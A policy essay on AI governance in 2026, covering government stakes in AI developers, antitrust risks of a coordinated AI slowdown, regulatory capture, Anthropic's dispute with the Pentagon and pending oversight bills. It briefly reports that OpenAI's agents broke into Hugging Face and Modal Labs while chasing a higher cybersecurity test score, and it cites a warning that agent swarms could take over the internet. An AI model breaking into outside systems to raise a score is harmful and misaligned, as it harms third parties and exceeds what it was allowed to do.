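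Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, which made the government's stake worth about $44 billion. The gain is a good argument for the state to ask for shares when it subsidises a company, but a weaker one for state ownership in general, because it comes from one company over one year and the government had not yet sold at that price.

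The US Steel arrangement gives the government power over some company decisions but no share of the profits. To win approval for its purchase by Japan's Nippon Steel in 2025, US Steel issued a single golden share to the government. The share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026), including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, transferring production or jobs abroad, and cutting promised investments. The president also chooses one independent director.

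In September 2025 US Steel told workers that it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, then reversed the decision after the commerce secretary reportedly threatened to use the government's golden share veto. The workers kept their jobs, but the company had to keep running a plant it saw no commercial need for.

A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto a merger with a rival, a transfer of model weights abroad or the release of a model above a certain danger threshold. Such a list is harder to write than the one for US Steel, because engineers can disagree about whether a new model is dangerous, while it is easy to tell whether a steel plant has closed. A list written in 2026 might also omit the decision that matters most in 2028.

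### Does the public have a claim to the profits?

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders compares AI to oil. Developers trained their models, mostly without paying, on books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people produced. Norway and Alaska invest oil revenues on behalf of their residents, and Sanders wants Americans to benefit from AI in the same way. Alaska paid residents $1,000 each in 2025.

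DeHaven replies that Norway and Alaska drew their money from resources they already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take shares in private companies. Writers and programmers outside the United States also produced much of the training data but would get no dividend. The oil comparison is therefore a better argument for compensating the people whose work developers used than for paying every American.

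Another argument for the stake is that if AI moves income from workers to shareholders, people who own no shares will lose, and a public fund would give them some. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump prefers this kind of "pre-distribution" to giving people cash.

A tax could achieve much of what a stake would. The federal government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits, which leaves $79 of every $100. A 5 per cent stake would entitle the state to about $4 of that. Raising the tax on AI companies to 25 per cent would bring in the same amount without making the state a shareholder. A stake can gain value before a company makes any profit, but the public could also lose if share prices fell. Sanders's office says the companies would bear such losses. That is true only in that the government would not have paid for its shares, because the dividend would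 still shrink with the fund.

Companies or shareholders may also challenge the bill's constitutionality, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but not when it collects a tax. A court would have to decide whether taking half of a company counts as a tax.

### Democratic control, or political control?

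In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) see public ownership as a way to give citizens a say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. Both work at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. They note that governments own part of Volkswagen and Renault, and they criticise the Trump administration for taking the Intel stake with almost no public debate.

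State ownership has had mixed results at Volkswagen. The German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes and two seats on the supervisory board, which have helped to protect local jobs but did not stop the company from cheating on emissions tests for years. After the scandal broke in 2015, the state's premier, who sat on the board, sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to parliament about it. He said that the company had only checked facts, but a premier without a board seat would have had less reason to send the draft.

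In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright state ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, which includes small stakes and profit-sharing. He warns that either would replace competition with political decisions and endanger free speech. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about politics. A government-appointed director could use a private meeting to press for changes to the answers, whereas a law with the same aim would be public and courts could strike it down.

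A small silent stake gives officials no new way to change a model's answers, so the danger is much greater with half of the votes. Officials can already pressure companies through regulation and purchasing. Sanders's bill tries to protect the commission from the president by allowing members to be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and it requires the commission to publish its votes. But the Supreme Court has struck down similar protections for the heads of two agencies since 2020. If it struck down these protections too, a president could gain influence over every leading American developer at once, which is close to what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

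### Owner, customer and regulator

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. If a safety rule delayed a new model and reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4 billion on a 5 per cent stake and $43 billion on a 50 per cent stake. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow.

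This conflict already existed in a mild form because the government taxes profits. It was more obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's offer became public while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Even if the offer was sincere, it could not be entirely voluntary while OpenAI needed the government's approval, and rivals may feel they have to match it.

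Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests keeping the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors would have a narrow financial mandate. This would stop officials from using the shares to give orders, but ministers would still have an incentive to protect the fund's value because they would know what a strict rule might cost it.

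### Would a stake protect the companies?

Kalash also warns that a company could treat giving the state a 1 to 5 per cent stake as political insurance, because it may cost less than an antitrust case or a forced split. Ethan Zuckerman makes a similar argument in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), suggesting that Anthropic and OpenAI may also want insurance against Chinese competition and weak profits. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt.

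Lenders might also assume that the government would rescue a company it partly owned. The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed cheaply for decades because investors expected a rescue, although their securities stated that the government did not guarantee them. The government did rescue the companies in 2008. If a similar belief let an AI developer borrow $100 billion at an interest rate one percentage point lower than its rivals', the developer would save $1 billion a year. Sanders's bill prohibits using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still use other money, and voters who received a dividend might demand a bailout.

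A fund that owns part of every competitor may also lose money when they compete on price. Suppose a price cut would earn OpenAI an extra $600 million by taking customers from Anthropic, which would lose $1 billion. OpenAI's other shareholders would want the price cut, but a fund that owned half of both companies would lose $200 million, even though customers would benefit. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all of the government's directors have the same goals. A fund without votes would have the same financial interest but could not act on it directly.

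### Does ownership change concentration?

A 5 per cent stake without votes would change who shares in the profits but would not reduce concentration, because the same companies would still own the chips and sell the models. Concentration could increase if the stake made officials reluctant to challenge the companies.

Giving the state half of the votes in each company would move power away from private owners but concentrate it further. With five equal developers, the HHI would stay at 2,000 if measured by company but rise to 10,000 if measured by the shareholder with the most votes, because the same commission would be that shareholder in all five. A French ministry that already worries about American orders would then be buying from companies half owned by the American government.

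A golden share could help keep the market competitive if it let the state veto mergers between developers or the sale of a developer to a cloud company, but it would not create new competitors.

That requires a public fund to invest in smaller companies. OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund includes investments in developers and in companies that use AI. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic AI start-ups. That is about a seventh of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, so it could not pay for a British frontier developer, but it could help young companies develop applications or cheaper methods.

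## Does competition law stand in the way of cooperation on AI safety?

A public fund with half the votes in every leading AI developer could make all of them slow down. If the developers instead agree among themselves to slow down, they may be breaking competition law, because rivals that jointly limit what they produce are acting as a cartel.

Suppose two developers each plan to spend $5 billion this year on a better model. If both do, neither gains on the other. If they agree to spend $2 billion each, both save $3 billion and keep their customers, who get weaker models than they otherwise would have. Suppose also that both developers believe the faster pace is dangerous. The agreement would have the same terms and the same effect on customers, so a court could not tell from the figures whether it was a safety pact or a cartel.

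A joint limit may also protect the companies already ahead. Google, which owns more AI chips than anyone else, rose from seventh place to first in the autumn of 2026. A cap on training compute would have removed much of its advantage in chips and made it easier for a company with better methods but fewer chips to keep the lead. A cap that applied only to the most capable models, however, would give followers a chance to catch up. If the leaders halved their pace, a follower four months behind that kept its full pace would catch up in eight months.

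### How the law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market, and the defendants can answer that it brings benefits, such as a better product. The defendants lose if they could have achieved the same benefits with an agreement that restricted competition less.

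Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that limits on output, like price-fixing, are a textbook example. A coordinated pause is on its face a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

The Supreme Court has made exceptions to the per se rule. In 1984 it declined to apply the rule to limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement between the teams. It still found the limits illegal under the rule of reason. AI developers could argue that safe AI also requires cooperation, but they have sold AI for years without such an agreement.

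Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation.

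The EU similarly separates agreements that restrict competition "by object", such as price-fixing, from those whose harmful effects authorities must show. In principle, companies can defend either kind if the agreement improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions and leaves substantial competition in the market.

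Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, because the Commission stopped approving individual agreements in advance in 2004. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that when competitors agree on common standards, the Commission now offers them limited protection only if the standards concern sustainability. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but this guidance does not bind the courts.

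The closest European precedent is a 2021 case in which the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had not fixed prices, but the Commission ruled that limiting technical development was a restriction by object. It also listed forms of cooperation it considered harmless, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. An agreement to hold back AI capabilities resembles the banned cooperation more than the permitted kind, although its purpose is to reduce harm.

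### From a call for a slower pace to a lawsuit

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's research institute said the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. By the end of July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

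On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

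Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, but Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He also wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible reason to want an agreement, but companies are drawn to cartels for the same reason.

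Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Two days later, Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

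Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation can keep newcomers out, while an exemption can stop the incumbents from competing with each other. Either measure alone is less dangerous, because incumbents that still compete cannot easily raise prices, and if the market is open, incumbents that stop competing attract newcomers.

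The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the companies want to protect their position from challengers. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Amodei's essay requested much less than a broad exemption, since permission to talk about safety would not cover an agreement to train smaller models.

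### The class action of 18 September

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

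The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

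The plaintiffs must first prove that there was an agreement, because companies can legally copy each other or share an opinion. Lehane's statement that OpenAI had worked with two rivals for weeks is therefore much better evidence than Musk's three-word post, though it leaves open what they worked on. The plaintiffs must also prove that the agreement restrained competition, and a promise to admit outside evaluators does not oblige anyone to delay a model.

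The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. This may be difficult, because Google released two new models within nine weeks of the filing, and one of them took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. They could reply that progress would have been faster without the agreement, but nobody can observe that.

If the plaintiffs succeeded, the damages could be large, because American antitrust law triples them. Suppose a jury found that a slower pace made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less each month to 30 million people for a year. The loss would be $360 million and the award $1.08 billion. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, which could limit talks between the companies even if the damages were small. The case had no reported ruling by early December 2026.

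### Which agreements are probably lawful today?

| Agreement between developers | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of a dangerous flaw | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| An open, voluntary testing standard | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| A joint promise to withhold models that fail the test | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| A joint cap on training compute | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |

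If one developer discovers that a prompt makes models write working malware, it can warn the others without limiting what any of them sells. Each company then decides for itself how to respond. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and a warning about a flaw in AI models is similar. Such warnings should leave out prices, customers and release dates. If a developer also disclosed that it would delay its next model until March, for example, its competitors would learn that they could delay theirs without falling behind.

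A common testing standard can even help competition, because it lets customers compare models more easily and lets a small developer prove that its model is as safe as a large developer's. But incumbents may write the standard to suit themselves. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with supporters to vote down plastic pipes. They claimed that plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against them in 1988. An AI test that cost $20 million would also favour incumbents, because OpenAI could easily afford it but it could ruin a start-up with $50 million.

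What the developers promise to do with the results also matters. In a scheme Felstead takes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The others then pause work on similar models until the developers have found a way to reduce the danger.

Companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself to pause under public pressure, and the most if they formally agree to pause. Having each developer sign a separate contract with the same auditor is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. Firm commitments, notices to rivals and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they also give a plaintiff written proof of an agreement.

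A joint cap on training compute has most of the features that courts dislike. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to use no more than 10²⁷ calculations to train any model, they could argue that computing power is an input rather than a product, and that customers will buy more AI if they trust it. This might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, since no American court has ruled on a cap like this. But the cap's purpose would be to slow the improvement of models, and it would stop a developer from winning customers by training a larger one.

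In Europe, the exhaust case suggests that the Commission would treat the cap as a restriction by object. The companies would then have to prove that the cap was indispensable, even though each could instead limit its own training or ask for a law. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $6.5 billion for one with a turnover of $65 billion. An American exemption would not protect the companies from a European fine.

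### Should the law change?

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports on a November survey of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. The paper does not name the experts or give their number, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how many lawyers hold each view.

Opponents of changing the law argue that the rule of reason already permits genuine cooperation on safety and that a standard-setting organisation could handle most of it. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Keeping the law as it is suits warnings and tests well but provides no lawful route to a cap, which some of these opponents would consider the right result.

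Guidance would mainly help companies whose cooperation is legal but whose lawyers are nervous. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies aimed to answer such requests within seven days. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs like the four subscribers could still sue even if the answer was favourable.

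Congress could exempt cooperation on AI safety from competition law. Lawfare published proposals in March for safe harbours that would protect responsible coordination, and Felstead wants any such protection to be narrow, with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion. The law could require officials to attend the companies' meetings, make the companies publish what they agreed, and end the exemption after two years unless Congress renewed it.

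Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can already approve voluntary agreements between competitors that serve national defence. The antitrust agencies supervise these agreements, and participants can use the approval as a defence in antitrust cases. The government relied on this procedure for medical supplies in 2020. Lawyers could dispute whether slower AI development serves national defence, and a president who calls the idea a conspiracy is unlikely to use the procedure.

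The government could also set the limits itself. If a law required every developer to stop at a certain capability threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. They want to leave limits on development to the government, and they suggest a structure for safety talks until it is ready to lead. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, also wants Congress to act and calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

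Amodei has moved closer to this position. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a general pacing rule and "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. An accord between the White House and AI companies had already recommended steps similar to his plan for evaluators. A law would remove most of the antitrust problem, but not Ferguson's worry about newcomers, since the largest companies would lobby over every threshold. Congress could reduce that danger by applying the limits only to frontier models.

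### Does competition make AI safer?

The EU's competition chief believes that competition itself lowers the risks of AI. Customers who have several suppliers can leave one whose model leaks their data or gives dangerous advice, and competitors have good reason to publicise its failures. Agreements between competitors can also delay safety improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and the companies settled. An agreed cap on AI training could similarly delay better safeguards if researchers need the most capable models to develop them.

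Amodei also thinks companies can compete on safety. Anthropic asks new employees who chose it because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators within a day is consistent with this, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

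Supporters of cooperation reply that rivalry makes developers hurry. Each developer may prefer that everyone slow down, but keep going because it expects the others to. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months, and no developer did. If one company paused alone, the main effect would be that it fell behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race for customers and investors is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he does not want the industry to police itself, least of all led by a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public.

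Both claims can be true of different risks. Competition promotes safety best when customers can see a danger and would suffer from it themselves, because they can then switch suppliers. It works badly when the harm falls on someone else. Hugging Face could not protect itself from OpenAI's agents by choosing another supplier, and OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave over an attack on another company. The case for letting developers coordinate is therefore stronger for preventing cyberattacks on outsiders than for preventing wrong answers to paying users.

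## Does oversight of AI companies give too much power to the state, or to the companies?

If a law limited AI development, developers would not have to agree on limits among themselves, but someone would still have to set the thresholds and decide who had crossed them. If the largest companies have too much influence over that work, the rules may protect them from smaller rivals. A president with too much influence could delay the models of a developer that criticises him, or punish one that refuses to give the army unrestricted use of its model.

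### How rules come to favour large companies

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that companies usually know much more than the regulator, so the regulator finds it hard not to defer to their expertise. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the knowledge and resources. Large companies also tend to propose their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to comply.

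A rule can favour large companies even if none of them lobbied for it. When the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside services, such as advertising and analytics tools, used by more than 27,000 websites. Within a week, websites with European visitors had cut their use of these services by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. The effect had faded by the end of the year.

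Capture can also produce weak rules, or none. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and the experts worried mainly about this outcome. A start-up and a consumer group may therefore both complain of capture but want opposite remedies.

In a 2026 study for the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, researchers at Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin, TU Delft and Carnegie Mellon catalogued 27 mechanisms of capture and identified 249 instances in news coverage. News coverage is good evidence of the forms that influence takes, but poor evidence of how common each form is. If journalists report one in ten of a famous executive's meetings with ministers but only one in a hundred of a trade association's, a count of articles will overstate the executive's activity tenfold relative to the association's.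 An article about a meeting also usually can't establish that the final rule would have been different without it.

Comparing what companies asked for with what the regulator then did gives better evidence. Jason and Susan Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), examined over 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments, and found that only business comments influenced the final rules. None of those rules concerned AI, and businesses may have submitted more useful comments.

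CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state AI bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Legislators may have given in to the companies, or preferred requirements that the companies had already shown to be workable.

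Money does not always buy influence. Leading the Future, a campaign group opposed to AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group declared no new donations in the quarter before the November 2026 elections, while groups that favour safety rules had become major funders. Those groups also have industry money, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to one of them.

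Nvidia's exports give more reason for suspicion. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would be worth about $22 billion.

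*Corporations and Regulators* (2013), a theoretical model of capture, recommends looking at gains like this one, which are easier to detect because they are far larger than any payment or job offer to an official. But a large gain is only a reason to investigate, because a good policy can also make a company rich, and officials may sincerely have believed that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

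### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The department wanted the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The department's spokesman denied this at the time, saying it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement.

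If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should decide on the uses than about the uses themselves. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not choose which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that the law had not caught up with AI that can combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

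The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms, or to label the company a "supply chain risk" and exclude it. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as essential and the second treated it as a danger. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the "supply chain risk" label and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label normally goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

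The department relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the department was punishing the company for publicly criticising the government's position in the contract talks, rather than acting on a credible threat (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but barred it from labelling Anthropic a security risk, making other agencies cut ties or stopping contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

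On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law. With one judge dissenting, it found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This ruling concerns military contracts (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic was considering its options in late September. Together, the two rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Anthropic out of military work but not to organise a wider boycott.

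The Pentagon has a reasonable case for refusing to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with an operation, but it could have met that concern by ending the contract. The label and the boycott also threatened Anthropic's other business, and every other developer would have seen that refusing the Pentagon could put its own business at risk.

Competition between developers strengthened the government's position. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump cut Anthropic off, and that Google later signed one too, which angered some employees. When several developers have comparable models, one company's refusal does little to stop a government from using AI for surveillance. If only one company had an adequate model, the military would have to accept its terms, and its managers would make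 decisions that voters expect elected politicians to make.

### A voluntary system with an unofficial veto

On 29 September, four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic signed an accord with the same administration. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vice President Vance presented it as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

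In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the end of January 2027. In early December the force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, but it has no deadline for finishing an audit.

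The force's three vice chairs have interests that could conflict. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, represented the Pentagon in the talks with Anthropic and is now responsible for setting up a system for companies to report incidents. Andrew Ferguson's FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which helped fund Leading the Future. None of this proves that anyone has acted improperly. But according to *Corporations and Regulators*, the conditions that invite capture include having few decision-makers, poor transparency, and movement between industry and government.

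Government review of new models before release is also officially voluntary. An executive order in June asked developers to submit frontier models for review 30 days before a full public release, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. But ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models, and in July the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its own. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that requires approval before release as "formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

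An informal veto can be worse for a developer than a formal one, because a company can challenge a written refusal in court but has nothing to appeal if an official phones and asks it to wait another month. A developer may hold the lead for only three weeks, so a month's delay could decide which company has the best model on the market. An official could use that power to punish a critic or help a friend, and outsiders would have trouble telling either from ordinary caution.

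A president can even influence who runs a company. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him over a scandal about Chinese intelligence. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but it reversed this decision within a week, after Trump and Vance pressed its directors. They did this without the votes that a large state shareholding would have given them. Huang had spent months cultivating the president, so it is also hard to say whether the state had captured the company or the reverse.

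### Who could block a model under the three bills?

Three proposals in Congress would replace this arrangement with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The new regulator | The developer can release it |
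| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The new regulator, by withholding approval | The developer has to wait |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | The commerce secretary | The developer can release it |

Under the MONITOR Act, a slow or understaffed regulator would hold up every new model, and an unfriendly one could stop a company by leaving its application unanswered. Under the other two, officials would have to make a decision and give reasons. But if they failed to notice a danger in time, the model would go on sale.

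The SAFE AI Act gives the most power to one politician, the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the law passed, while most of its other provisions would take 18 months to apply. The sponsors describe the emergency power as "targeted" and limited to serious and immediate danger, and they promise due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

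Federal courts would normally review a block under any of the three. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets a company challenge a department's final decision unless Congress has barred such challenges, and judges can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the department's powers. But judges usually defer to departments on technical questions, and would defer even more on secret intelligence.

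Court review may also come too late. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March and waited more than five months for a final ruling in California. If a court took as long to overturn an illegal block, several rivals could take the lead before the ruling. Congress could shorten the wait by making a block expire after 30 days unless a judge extended it. The government would have to justify the block, but the judge would have only a month to evaluate a model that its developers do not fully understand.

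### Do the safeguards work?

Anthropic's case is the best evidence so far that courts can restrain how the government uses its power over an AI company. A judge ruled against the president and the defence secretary on what they called a matter of national security. The appeals court's ruling a month later shows how much the result can depend on the law and the judges. Anthropic could also afford two lawsuits against its own government, which a start-up that relied on federal contracts might not have survived.

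Congress can force secrets into the open, but passing laws is harder. In November the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records that revealed the approved chip sales to China, even though his party held the White House. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

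From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Those majorities are large enough to issue subpoenas, but not to override a veto or end a Senate filibuster without Republican votes. Some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

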